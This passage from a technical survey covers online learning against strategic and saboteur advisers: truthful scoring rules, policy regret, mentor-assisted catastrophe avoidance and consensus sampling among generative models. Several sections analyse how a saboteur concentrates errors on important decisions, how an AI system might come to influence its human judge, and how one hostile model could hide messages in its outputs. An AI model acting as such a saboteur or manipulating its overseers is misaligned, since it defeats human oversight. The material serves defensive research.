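The gains and losses in share cancel, so the shares still add up to 1 and the aggregator never has to rescale them. On the first day of the rain example, A, B and C reported 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and it rained. Their quadratic losses are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.64, which average 0.27. With η = 0.5, their shares move from a third each to 38%, 35% and 27%. Each adviser's new share is linear in its own quadratic loss, so it does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

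The resulting belief regret is at most 2√(T ln N) for N advisers and T rounds, or about 96 for ten advisers and 1,000 rounds. That is nearly three times Hedge's bound against reports, but it grows at the same rate. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) explains that a rule that computes the new shares from the old shares, the reports and the outcome can be truthful only if it is equivalent to a betting scheme of this kind. In such a scheme, nobody can lose more than their stake and all the stakes are paid back out.

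With bandit feedback, the algorithm by Freeman and colleagues has regret of order T^(2/3)(N ln N)^(1/3). *Incentive-compatible Bandits* reports that no choice of settings can improve this algorithm's T^(2/3) factor, but the result doesn't cover truthful rules in general.

### Advisers who plan ahead

Most advisers would accept less influence in the next round in return for more later, and contests show how far such planning can distort reports. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice says 0.5, Bob says 0.9 and Charlie says 0.1. Alice is the best forecaster but can't win, because Bob is closer if the event happens and Charlie is closer if it doesn't. If she says 0 or 1, she wins half the time. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict basketball results,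 run by the data science site Kaggle, admitted to skewing his predictions.

Advisers can also misreport in the opposite direction. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) finds settings in which the best forecaster gains by moving their report towards everyone else's, because this reduces the role of luck.

Following the leader is a contest of this kind, repeated every round. Multiplicative weights makes the competition less intense, because one more good score raises an adviser's chance of selection only slightly. When the learning rate η is small, that chance is nearly linear in the adviser's quadratic score, so the best report is close to the adviser's true belief. Frongillo and colleagues prove that for any report more than 4η from that belief, some other report is better whatever the adviser's rivals do. The result holds however the adviser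 weights future rounds.

The regret bound follows in three steps:

1. Against the reports, multiplicative weights have a regret of at most (ln N)/η + 2ηT.
2. Moving a report by 4η changes its quadratic loss by at most 8η, so shading adds at most 8ηT over the whole game.
3. The total is (ln N)/η + 10ηT. The best learning rate is √(ln N/(10T)), which gives a belief regret of at most 2√(10T ln N).

For ten advisers and 1,000 rounds, reports stay within 0.061 of beliefs and the bound is about 303, which is too large to be very useful. For 100,000 rounds, reports stay within 0.006 of beliefs and the bound is about 3,035, or 0.03 per round. An aggregator that already uses multiplicative weights with quadratic loss and a low learning rate therefore needs no new algorithm. A still lower rate may be worthwhile, since advisers who can gain a little by misreporting may spend time working out how to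 do so instead of improving their forecasts.

Adding random noise to the advisers' totals, as Hannan did in the 1950s, can also work, but the type of noise matters. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) studies aggregators that pick several advisers at once and finds that Laplace noise keeps reports close to beliefs but Gaussian noise does not. Gaussian noise rarely takes very large values, so an adviser far behind needs an extreme draw to be picked. A single lucky score multiplies its chances, which gives it a reason to gamble.

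Exact honesty is possible for far-sighted advisers if the aggregator chooses by lottery. Jens Witkowski and colleagues had designed a lottery for one-off contests, called ELF, which awards one point per event, with better odds for better forecasts. The version for repeated advice hands out black marks instead. Before every round, the aggregator goes through these steps:

1. For each past round, it draws one adviser uniformly at random.
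2. It gives that adviser a black mark with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is the adviser's quadratic loss in that round.
3. It follows the adviser with the fewest marks and breaks ties at random.

It then discards the marks and draws new ones before the next round. An adviser's report affects only its own chance of a mark for that round, and this chance rises linearly with its quadratic loss. Fewer marks are always better for an adviser, so reporting honestly is strictly its best strategy over any horizon.

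The belief regret is of order √(TN) log T. With a thousand advisers, √N is about 12 times √(ln N), so requiring exact rather than approximate honesty increases regret substantially when the pool is large. Regret is higher because the lottery uses only one adviser's loss from each round, much as if the aggregator had bandit feedback. Giving marks to several advisers at once would use more of the data, but their marks would then depend on the same outcome, and honesty would stop being optimal. Nobody has proved that every exactly truthful rule must have regret this large.

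The lottery also works with true bandit feedback. The aggregator follows a random adviser in a small fraction of rounds, about 4.6% for ten advisers and 100,000 rounds, and bases the lottery on those rounds alone. The belief regret is then of order T^(2/3)N^(1/3) log T.

### What advisers must believe and want

These theorems restore the guarantee against beliefs by making assumptions again, this time about the advisers. For far-sighted advisers, one assumption is that they believe the rounds are independent. Without it, an adviser may gain by misreporting. Suppose adviser A thinks there is an even chance of rain on the first day. A also thinks that if it rains, its rival B must have a good model and will be hard to beat all year, but if it stays dry, B will do badly and A will finish ahead anyway. A's first-day score then affects its chance of finishing ahead only if it rains, so A reports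 a probability of rain close to 1.

The bounds cover any sequence of outcomes fixed in advance, so the weather need not be independent from day to day, but what the advisers believe about it matters. Real forecasters believe that wet days come in runs and that a rival who did well last week has probably found something useful. Frongillo and colleagues make the stronger assumption that advisers never change their beliefs in response to what others do.

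The other assumption is that advisers care only about being selected. Boutilier studies an adviser with a stake in the decision. For example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will hire a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is above some threshold. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor hires it.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the kickback is £4, and the mayor pays the forecaster £100 times one minus the quadratic loss. A forecaster who believes 0.4 loses about £1 in expected pay by reporting just over 0.5, but gains the £4 kickback. In general, a lie that moves the report by d costs the forecaster £100 × d², so it will lie whenever its belief is between 0.3 and 0.5. Raising the fee to £10,000 shrinks that range to between 0.48 and 0.5, but costs the mayor far more.

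Boutilier proposes cancelling the adviser's stake. If the mayor pays an extra £4 whenever she chooses the park, the forecaster no longer cares where the ceremony takes place, and the quadratic score makes honesty optimal again. This works only if she knows the stake. If the kickback is actually £5, £1 of the stake remains, and the forecaster will still lie when his belief is between 0.4 and 0.5. Boutilier derives general bounds of this kind on how far an adviser will misreport and how much the decision-maker can lose. He also points out that the incentives need to be strong only near the threshold, since a lie elsewhere doesn't change the decision.

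Scoring rules don't restrain a saboteur in the same way. It wants a larger share of the weight only to do harm, so it will lie whenever it values the damage more than the share it would lose, as the adaptive saboteur did whenever it held half the weight. Someone who knew exactly how much the saboteur valued each loss could in theory offer a large enough reward for honesty, but the reward would have to grow with the harm, and a saboteur has every reason to exaggerate how much it values that harm. An adviser with a stake falls between the two, because the aggregator can make it honest again if its stake is known, and can limit its lies if the stake is small.

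In a pool that mixes self-interested advisers with saboteurs, the betting rule still makes honesty the best report for an adviser who cares about the next round, even if every other adviser is a saboteur. Because the regret bound also holds for any reports, an aggregator with quadratic loss loses at most 2√(T ln N) more than the beliefs of the best self-interested adviser would have lost, however many of the N advisers are saboteurs. The case of far-sighted advisers is less settled. Frongillo and colleagues treat rivals' reports as fixed in advance and only conjecture that their result extends to rivals who react to one another. If a saboteur reacts to others' reports, a self-interested adviser might benefit from shading today's report to influence the saboteur's lies tomorrow.

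## Advisers who react to being trusted, and errors saved for important decisions

Ordinary regret ignores how advisers would have reacted to different choices, which can make it badly misleading.

Suppose adviser A works carefully only if the aggregator followed it the day before. It loses 0.1 on days when it works carefully and 0.6 on other days. Adviser B loses 0.3 every day, whether or not it is followed. If the aggregator follows B for 1,000 days, it loses 300, while A's recorded loss is 600. The aggregator's regret is zero because B has the lowest recorded loss. But if the aggregator had followed A from the start, it would have lost 0.6 on the first day and 0.1 on each of the others, for a total of 100.5.

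Hedge makes this mistake even without a saboteur. It starts with equal shares, so it follows A about half the time, and A's loss averages about 0.35. B's average loss is lower, so Hedge reduces A's share, which makes A's advice even worse.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that catches this. Write x_t for the adviser followed in round t. The loss in that round is a function f_t of every choice so far, so an opponent can react to the whole history. The two kinds of regret are then

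ordinary regret = Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_(t−1), y)

policy regret = Σ f_t(x_1, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y).

Ordinary regret changes only the current choice to y and leaves past choices as they were. It compares the aggregator with one that secretly follows y while the opponent keeps reacting to the real choices, which no aggregator can do. Policy regret changes the choice to y in every round. If the aggregator picks at random, both measures use expected losses. In the example with A and B, ordinary regret is 0 and policy regret is 199.5. The two measures agree against an oblivious opponent.

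Bad behaviour can even lower ordinary regret. Arora and colleagues point out that a rule could keep its regret low by provoking the opponent into making every option equally bad. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In the paper's version, each player earns 0.6 a round if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. Players who minimise ordinary regret end up defecting. Two players who copy each other's last move cooperate throughout, but their ordinary regret is high because each would have gained by defecting if the other had kept cooperating regardless.

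### One wrong first choice

No rule has policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds against every adaptive opponent. The proof by Arora and colleagues needs only one choice:

1. In round 1, the rule follows each of N advisers with some probability. At least one adviser, y, has a probability p of 1/N or more.
2. The opponent knows the rule but not its coin tosses. It sets every loss in round 1 to 0.
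3. From round 2 on, every adviser loses 1 if the aggregator followed y in round 1, and 0 otherwise.
4. The aggregator's expected total loss is p(T − 1).
5. Following any other adviser throughout would have cost nothing, so the policy regret is at least (T − 1)/N.

For ten advisers and 1,000 rounds, that is 99.9. The ordinary regret is zero because all the advisers have the same loss in every round. The aggregator can't recover by learning later, just as it can't after a mistake that ends the game.

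*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) argues that low policy regret and low ordinary regret can also be incompatible. Suppose there are two advisers, and the aggregator loses 0.5 for following the same one as in the last two rounds, 0.1 for dropping an adviser it followed in both, and 1 in the round after any switch. Never switching loses 500 over 1,000 rounds, about the least possible. But following the other adviser would have lost only 0.1 in each of those rounds, so the ordinary regret is about 400. Switching every second round brings the ordinary regret below zero but loses 550. The paper's own example uses a loss of 0 instead of 0.1. It doesn't quite show the incompatibility, because switching every second round then loses only 500 and does well on both measures.

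The same paper shows that the conflict disappears when the opponent is a learner using a stable low-regret rule, such as multiplicative weights. Changing a few of the aggregator's moves then shifts the opponent's behaviour only slightly. However, this result compares what happened with what would have happened if the aggregator's most recent choices had been different, not if the history had been different from the start.

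### Acting in blocks

An opponent has bounded memory if its losses depend only on the aggregator's current choice and its last m choices. Adviser A, who cares only about yesterday, has m = 1. Against such opponents, Arora and colleagues convert any low-regret bandit rule into one with low policy regret:

1. Divide the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m.
2. At the start of each block, let the bandit rule pick an adviser, and follow that adviser for the whole block.
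3. At the end of the block, give the rule one number, the average loss over the block.

After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent remembers nothing but the current adviser. From then on, the losses are the same as if the aggregator had followed that adviser from the beginning. If R(J) is the rule's ordinary regret bound over J rounds, then

policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

The first term reflects that each of the rule's decisions now lasts τ rounds. The second covers the m distorted rounds in each block, and the third covers an incomplete block at the end. With Exp3, the first term is proportional to √(Tτ), so blocks of about T^(1/3) rounds balance the first two terms and give policy regret of order T^(2/3).

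In the example with A and B, following A for a block of ten days gives a total loss of at most 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.5, or 0.15 a day, so A now does better than B. The aggregator has to judge A on the blocks in which it followed A. Watching A's work for other people, or A's unused recommendations, would show only how A behaves when the aggregator ignores it.

This bound is much weaker than Hedge's bound on ordinary regret with full feedback. For ten advisers, a million rounds and m = 1, it is about 109,000, or 0.11 per round, compared with 1,073 in total for Hedge. If the opponent remembers ten rounds and the aggregator knows this, blocks of about 135 rounds give a bound of about 222,000. For 1,000 rounds, the bound exceeds 1,000 even with m = 1, so it provides no guarantee.

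Much of this extra loss is unavoidable. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) considers an investor who uses one financial adviser at a time and pays 1 for each change of adviser. This is a mild case of an opponent with m = 1. Suppose all the advisers' losses rise and fall together, but one adviser is always better by a small amount ε. An investor who stays with one adviser cannot separate that adviser's quality from the common movement. The investor can detect the difference only by switching, about 1/ε² times. If ε is T^(−1/3), an investor who switches that often pays about T^(2/3), and one who doesn't loses about εT, which is also T^(2/3).

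Dekel and colleagues proved this up to logarithmic factors, and Gan (2026) found the exact rate, (T/log T)^(2/3), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*. Simple blocks are therefore slightly worse than optimal when the only reaction is a switching charge. Gan's method makes up to four switches at random times within each block and gives more weight to losses observed near a switch. For ten advisers and a million rounds, the logarithmic factor is about 5, though the theorem doesn't specify the constants.

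Full feedback removes the difficulty for switching charges but not for opponents with memory in general. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) shows that an opponent who remembers two past choices can force regret of order T^(2/3) even if the aggregator sees every loss. However, the proof lets losses drift outside the usual range from 0 to 1. The table gives the best achievable growth of policy regret, ignoring logarithmic factors.

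| Opponent | Full feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Oblivious, with a charge for switching | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Remembers a fixed number of past choices, at least two | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Remembers everything | T | T |

### Opponents who react by a fixed rule

An adviser's reaction may also change the situation the learner faces at the next decision. Game theorists model this with Markov games, in which a state changes from step to step depending on both players' moves. One example is a self-driving car among human drivers who adjust to it. The learner chooses a complete plan for each episode, and the opponent responds to the learner's recent plans.

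Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, found that an opponent with bounded memory can still be too hard to learn against. If the opponent's response rule can change between episodes, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with episode length. Even a fixed rule can be too hard to learn if it treats similar plans in unrelated ways, because the learner may have to try nearly every plan. With two actions, ten states and five steps, there are 2^50 plans, about a quadrillion. Policy regret of order √T becomes possible if the opponent has bounded memory, uses a fixed rule and responds similarly to similar plans.

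*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) gets the same rate when the learner sees only part of the state, and proves that no method can improve on √T. The learner commits to one plan for up to 2 episodes, then 4, then 8 and so on. It discards the first few episodes with each plan while the opponent adjusts, and drops the plan early if the results contradict the model used to choose it. The method also works if the opponent's memory fades gradually instead of stopping at a cutoff. The theorem concerns only the number of episodes, and finding the best plan can take an impractical amount of computation.

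Liu and colleagues set a harder target, in which the comparison strategy may react to the opponent, as tit-for-tat does. They prove that low regret then requires both sides to have imperfect memories. A short memory alone isn't enough, because recent moves can carry old information. For example, an adviser who remembers only yesterday can keep punishing an old event forever if it gives bad advice whenever it gave bad advice the day before. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of old events on both sides fades exponentially.

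The √T rate improves on T^(2/3) because the opponent's response rule is fixed, so what the learner discovers about it early on remains true. Like the i.i.d. assumption, a fixed rule is an assumption about behaviour that a hostile adviser can break. It is more plausible for drivers, customers or a market than for a saboteur.

Low policy regret isn't always desirable, either. In his essay on Arbital, Christiano considers an AI system that acts and then gets a score from a human user, whose judgement the action may have influenced. A guarantee can either treat the scoring as fixed or include the system's effect on it. He thinks the first kind is usually easier to obtain and more useful for keeping AI under control. The system is the learner here and the human reacts to it, so low policy regret could mean that the system has become good at influencing its judge.

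### Points earned on trivial details

Regret has another weakness, even when advisers don't react to being trusted. It is a total over all questions, so an adviser can make up for errors on important questions by doing well on trivial ones.

Christiano's essay gives an extreme case. Suppose our only guarantee about a predictor is that it does at least as well in total as any strategy a human could carry out. Suppose it can also predict some trivial detail that looks random to people. Each correct prediction of that detail can make up for one completely wrong answer when someone relies on the predictor for an important decision. If there are more trivial details than important decisions, the predictor can get every important decision wrong and still meet the guarantee.

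Hedge's bound also allows errors to be concentrated on important decisions. For ten advisers and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 33.9. If only 20 of the decisions matter, an aggregator could get all 20 wrong, match the best adviser on the rest, and still be within the bound.

A saboteur can cause this. Suppose nine honest advisers lose 0.1 in every round. The tenth loses 0 in 980 trivial rounds and 1 in the 20 important ones, which fall on every 25th round in the second half of the game. By then Hedge gives the saboteur more than 99% of the weight, so the aggregator loses almost exactly 20 on the important decisions, where any honest adviser would have lost 2. The aggregator's total loss is about 37 and the saboteur's is 20, so the regret is only about 17. Each honest adviser loses 100 in total, so judged by total loss, the aggregator was right to trust the saboteur. In Christiano's terms, the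 saboteur earned 98 points on trivial rounds and spent 18 on important ones.

The table compares some remedies in this example. The last column is each method's regret bound plus the loss of an honest adviser, capped at the maximum of 20. The last row uses the loss of the added adviser instead.

| Method | Loss on the 20 important decisions | Most that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| One Hedge for all rounds | 20.0 | 20 |
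| A separate Hedge for the important rounds | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| One Hedge, with important losses counting 50 times as much | 2.4 | 8.8 |
| One Hedge, with an added adviser that copies the saboteur on trivial rounds and an honest adviser on important ones | 6.6 | 20 |

### Separate records and weighted losses

A separate copy of Hedge that uses only the important rounds gives advisers no credit for good work on trivial ones. With ten advisers, its regret over 20 important rounds is at most √((20 ln 10)/2), or 4.8. Important rounds must be identifiable before the aggregator decides, so that it can use the right copy. There must also be enough of them to learn from. With five, the bound is 2.4, or nearly 0.5 per round, and with one it is 1.07, which is more than the maximum loss in a single round.

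Weighting losses by their stakes works without sorting the rounds into two groups. If round t has stake s_t, its weighted loss lies between 0 and s_t, and the term η²/8 in Hedge's proof becomes η²s_t²/8. With the best learning rate, the bound is then

weighted regret ≤ √((ln N)/2 × Σ s_t²).

With a stake of 1 for each important round and 0.02 for each trivial one, this is 4.85. Hedge uses the stake only to update the weights, so the aggregator can learn the stake after the decision. But it needs a rough estimate of the sum of squared stakes in advance to choose the learning rate. This method, too, fails if a decision looks trivial when the aggregator updates the weights but proves important years later.

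A few very large stakes dominate the sum of squares. If one decision far outweighs all the others together, the bound for ten advisers is about 1.07 times that decision's stake, which again guarantees nothing. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano makes this limit part of the definition of a problem. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. He wants an AI system's total utility to be at most order ρk√T below that of a system acting as intended, where ρ is the most that one decision can matter and k is the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from the results of one. With T = 10,000 and ρ = 1, and ignoring constants, the shortfall is 100 if the system learns after every decision and 3,000 if it learns after 30. Christiano warns that even low-stakes situations can be dangerous, because things may get worse in thousands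 of small steps that people don't understand.

### Comparing a predictor with modified versions of itself

Christiano's own reply to the points argument is to require that the predictor do at least as well as any simple modification of itself, including a team that consults it on most questions and uses ordinary human judgement on important ones. A predictor that wastes its points does much worse than such a team. He calls this approach "unsatisfying" and says we shouldn't have to cope with such unnatural behaviour, but a saboteur would naturally behave this way. More optimistically, *low stakes alignment* suggests that methods like those for ordinary regret can give bounds against the best modified version of the predictor.

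The modifications have to depend on which rounds matter. The existing notion of swap regret compares the aggregator with versions of itself that replace one adviser with another in every round where the aggregator chose the first. Arora and colleagues extend their block method to swap regret. This measure would not reveal the saboteur, because replacing the saboteur with an honest adviser in all 1,000 rounds would raise the total loss from 37 to about 100.

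The added adviser in the table is the right kind of modification. It cuts the loss on important decisions from 20.0 to 6.6, but the regret bound for eleven advisers over 1,000 rounds is 34.6, so the bound still doesn't rule out errors on all 20 important decisions. An aggregator that doesn't know which rounds matter could add advisers to cover many possibilities. Combining 1,000 candidate descriptions of the important rounds with every pair of original advisers gives 100,000 combinations and raises the bound to about 76. This increase is small relative to the number of combinations, but it puts the bound even further above 20.

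A saboteur also has to know which rounds matter. If it doesn't, and spreads its 20 errors at random over the 1,000 rounds, an average of only 0.4 errors fall on important decisions. An aggregator can protect itself by disguising important questions as routine ones. It is most vulnerable when the adviser can recognise important questions and it cannot, as when a lawyer knows which clause of a contract will matter and the client does not.

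## Irreversible mistakes and decisions without feedback

Hedge identifies a bad adviser only from its recorded losses, so the regret bound is useful only if the aggregator can survive errors and observe them. A few dozen extra errors are tolerable when a shopkeeper orders stock, but not when a surgeon operates. Weighting important losses more heavily doesn't help if no further decisions are possible after the first error. Errors that nobody notices are never recorded as losses, so Hedge doesn't reduce the weight of the adviser who made them.

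### Asking a mentor

An agent that can learn only by trying things has no safe way to begin, because any untried action might be disastrous. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can also ask a mentor, as an AI system might ask the doctor who supervises it. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. Each round goes as follows:

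1. The agent sees an input, such as an X-ray.
2. It chooses an action itself or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do.
3. The action has a payoff, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened yet.

The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of the payoffs, so an agent that gets 1,000 payoffs of 0.999 in a row has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

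Regret in this game is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the rounds minus the agent's chance. This total has to approach zero as the planned length of the game grows, whereas with Hedge it was enough for the average regret per round to shrink. The share of rounds in which the agent asks must also approach zero, since an agent that always asked would match the mentor but never learn to work alone. The agent never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe has happened but not how probable it was.

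To act without asking, the agent has to rely on similar cases, so Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization". If the agent takes an action that the mentor chose for another input at distance r, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is within L × r of the mentor's, where L is a fixed number. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks. Without this assumption, no agent that asks rarely can be safe, even if the mentor follows a simple policy.

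### Why similar cases are not enough

Local generalization alone doesn't make rare questions safe either. Plaut and colleagues prove this with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe and an agent that has to guess most of the time. Here is their construction for a million rounds, 10,000 questions and L = 1:

1. Each input is a random number between 0 and 1. Divide the range into 100,000 equal sections, and toss a coin for each section to decide which of two actions is safe there.
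2. The safe action carries no risk. The risk of the other is zero at the edges of the section and rises to 1 in 200,000 in the middle, which is as much as local generalization allows. It averages 1 in 400,000.
3. The agent's questions reveal the safe action in at most 10,000 sections, so at least 90% of sections remain unknown.
4. In those sections the agent is wrong half the time, which makes about 450,000 wrong actions.
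5. The risks add up to about 1.1, so the agent avoids catastrophe with probability e^(−1.1), or about one third.

With a billion rounds, a million questions and 32 million sections, that probability falls to about 2%. In general, if the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question shrinks to zero, the worst-case chance of avoiding catastrophe does too. The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds, because the agent can ask about most of the sections if there are too few, and each wrong action is nearly harmless if there are too many.

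The inputs in this example are i.i.d., so the agent fails without any adversary.

### Hedge with a check for unfamiliar cases

The example works because the mentor's policy gets more complicated as the game gets longer. To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and they limit how complicated the class can be. If an opponent picks the inputs freely, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension. This means an opponent can force only a limited number of errors on a good learner if one policy in the class is always right.

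A weaker condition, finite VC dimension, is enough if the opponent can choose only the distribution each input is drawn from and can't concentrate the probability on a tiny set of inputs. Finite VC dimension means that, beyond some number of inputs, the policies can no longer produce every possible pattern of answers. With the opponent restricted this way, yes-or-no thresholds become learnable, although no method could learn them when an opponent picked exact midpoints.

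The algorithm adds a safety check to Hedge:

1. Hedge treats the candidate policies as advisers and picks one of them.
2. In a small random share of rounds, the agent asks the mentor. The answer shows which candidates were wrong, so Hedge can update all their weights.
3. In the other rounds, the agent looks for a past question to which the mentor answered with the action that Hedge's pick now recommends. If the nearest such case is close enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks.

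Hedge limits the number of errors, and the check limits the harm from each one. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, L = 1, and the game lasts a million rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks at random in a tenth of the rounds and makes about 100 errors. It acts alone only when the nearest matching case is within 0.0001, so the errors add about 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 to the risk of catastrophe.

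The agent's decisions don't depend on the payoffs, so the guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, and nobody has to list the possible catastrophes in advance.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to learning algorithms other than Hedge. This version requires fewer questions but has a slightly weaker bound on the added risk. The table compares the two versions over a million rounds, again without constants and logarithms.

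| Numbers needed to describe an input | 2024: share of rounds with questions | 2024: added risk | 2025: share of rounds with questions | 2025: added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.06 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 | 53% | 0.53 |

Most real situations take far more than ten numbers to describe, yet even with ten the guarantee is nearly worthless. The newer version would need about 10^22 rounds to bring the share of questions down to 10%. It needs so many because the agent starts with no data and has to cover the whole space of inputs with questions. The 2025 paper suggests that existing records of the mentor's decisions could greatly reduce the number.

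Both versions also need a perfect measure of how similar two inputs are, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. Both assume the mentor is trustworthy. The agent's regret is measured against the mentor's policy, so if the mentor is a saboteur, the agent can copy a disastrous policy with almost no regret.

### Earning rewards as well as surviving

Avoiding catastrophe is rarely the only goal. A self-driving car that never leaves the garage is safe but useless. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues therefore adds rewards to the problem. In its setting, actions can permanently change the agent's situation, and nobody resets it.

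In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, the agent's first action leads either to high rewards forever or to low rewards forever, and nothing indicates which action leads where. Every action in Hell is equally bad, so an agent there can have zero regret from then on if regret compares only the actions available there. The paper's measure, like policy regret, instead compares the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, with each following its own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, and the rewards are 1 and 0 a round, the regret over 1,000 rounds is 999.

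The agent can fall behind the mentor by getting into worse situations or by acting worse in the situations it is in. Acting worse is easier to limit, because closely matching the mentor's actions is enough. To limit the harm from worse situations, the proof uses the earlier guarantee, which covers every suitable payoff function. A payoff can represent the chance of moving into a particular set of situations, so the agent ends up in good situations nearly as often as the mentor would. The regret in total reward is then at most T + 1 times the bound on added risk. That bound shrinks as T grows, so the average regret per round approaches zero, as does the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question.

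It doesn't follow that avoiding one particular catastrophe brings high rewards. The proof needs an algorithm that would avoid any catastrophe local generalization allows.

Maillard and colleagues and Kosoy proved earlier guarantees of this kind in 2019. Both guarantees assumed a finite number of situations, so the agent could eventually ask about every one. But Kosoy's agent could do better than its mentor. If the mentor took only safe actions and sometimes the best one, the agent's rewards approached the best possible. The agent in the 2025 paper has no guarantee of doing better than its mentor.

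### Harm that nobody can see

A mentor can't help with dangers they can't recognise. A long program can contain a security hole, and an ordinary-looking picture can carry a secret message, in ways that are provably impossible to detect by inspection. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method for such cases that needs no feedback.

The advisers are k generative models, such as language models or image generators. Given a prompt, each model assigns a probability to every possible output. The aggregator can draw outputs from any model and calculate how likely each of the other models is to produce them. A model's risk is the probability that it produces an unsafe output. The user assumes that at least s of the k models have low risk, without knowing which ones. The method doesn't require anyone to be able to tell safe outputs from unsafe ones.

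The method relies on agreement. If one model often produces a particular output that the others would almost never produce, that output is suspect, even if it looks harmless. The user chooses s and a whole number R, and the aggregator proceeds as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models assigns to that output.
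3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k. Return the output with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. After a rejection, start again with a new draw. After R rejections, abstain, which means giving no answer.

In an example with three models and s = 2, the models assign an output probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The two smallest average 0.015 and all three average 0.02, so the aggregator accepts the output with probability 0.015/0.02 = 0.75. If a hostile model instead assigns its output a probability of 0.5 and the other two each assign it one in a million, the aggregator accepts it with a probability of about six in a million.

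The risk of the whole procedure is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. The proof is short:

1. In any one attempt, the chance of drawing a given output is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance ratio cancels that average. The chance of drawing and returning the output is therefore the average of its s smallest probabilities.
2. That average is no larger than the average over any other s models, including the s models with the lowest risk.
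3. Adding up over all unsafe outputs, the chance that one attempt returns an unsafe output is at most the average risk of the safest s models.
4. There are at most R attempts, so by the union bound the total chance is at most R times as large.

Suppose three models have risks of 0.9, 0.001 and 0.001. An aggregator that picks one at random has a risk of (0.9 + 0.001 + 0.001)/3, or about 0.30. Hedge would do no better on its first decision, because it starts with equal shares. Consensus sampling with s = 2 and R = 10 has a risk of at most 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. This bound holds even if an adversary who knows exactly how the algorithm works controls the first model.

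### Abstention and overlap

An algorithm that always abstains is safe, so the risk bound means little without a limit on abstention. The aggregator abstains often if the safe models rarely agree. Kalai and colleagues measure this agreement by overlap, which they calculate by finding the smallest probability that any safe model assigns to each possible output and adding up these probabilities. The overlap is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they have no outputs in common.

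Suppose the two safe models in the example have an overlap of 0.2. The hostile model can block the most answers by assigning zero probability to every output the safe models could produce. The average of the two smallest probabilities for each output is then half the smaller of the safe models' probabilities. Each attempt therefore returns an output with probability 0.1, half the overlap, and the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9^R.

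| R | Risk at most, for any overlap | Risk at most, if overlap is 0.2 | Abstention at most, if overlap is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0065 | 35% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.0099 | 0.5% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.01 | below one in a billion |

With this much overlap, the risk would stay at or below 0.01 even with unlimited attempts, because the aggregator would usually find a widely supported output before accepting a bad one. The limit on attempts matters when the overlap is much lower than the user hoped. Kalai and colleagues prove that any rule that abstains less often has a higher worst-case risk.

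Low overlap is the main practical obstacle. Even harmless language models may share very little probability on long answers, because small differences in wording accumulate. Overlap is higher for short answers, such as yes or no and chemical formulas. Kalai and colleagues also suggest having a small, trusted model write the final answer, with hints from larger ones. Either way, the method discards good answers that only one model could have produced, because they are hard to distinguish from sabotage by a single model.

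One experiment tested the method on images that might contain a hidden 20-digit number, using two ordinary sources and one hostile one. Over 30 prompts, the aggregator never returned an image with a hidden number, and abstentions fell from 37% with one attempt to none with four. But both ordinary sources used the same image model, so their overlap was perfect. The hostile source was also easy to identify because it assigned probability 1 to its own image. The test shows that the algorithm works as designed, but not that independently trained models would overlap enough.

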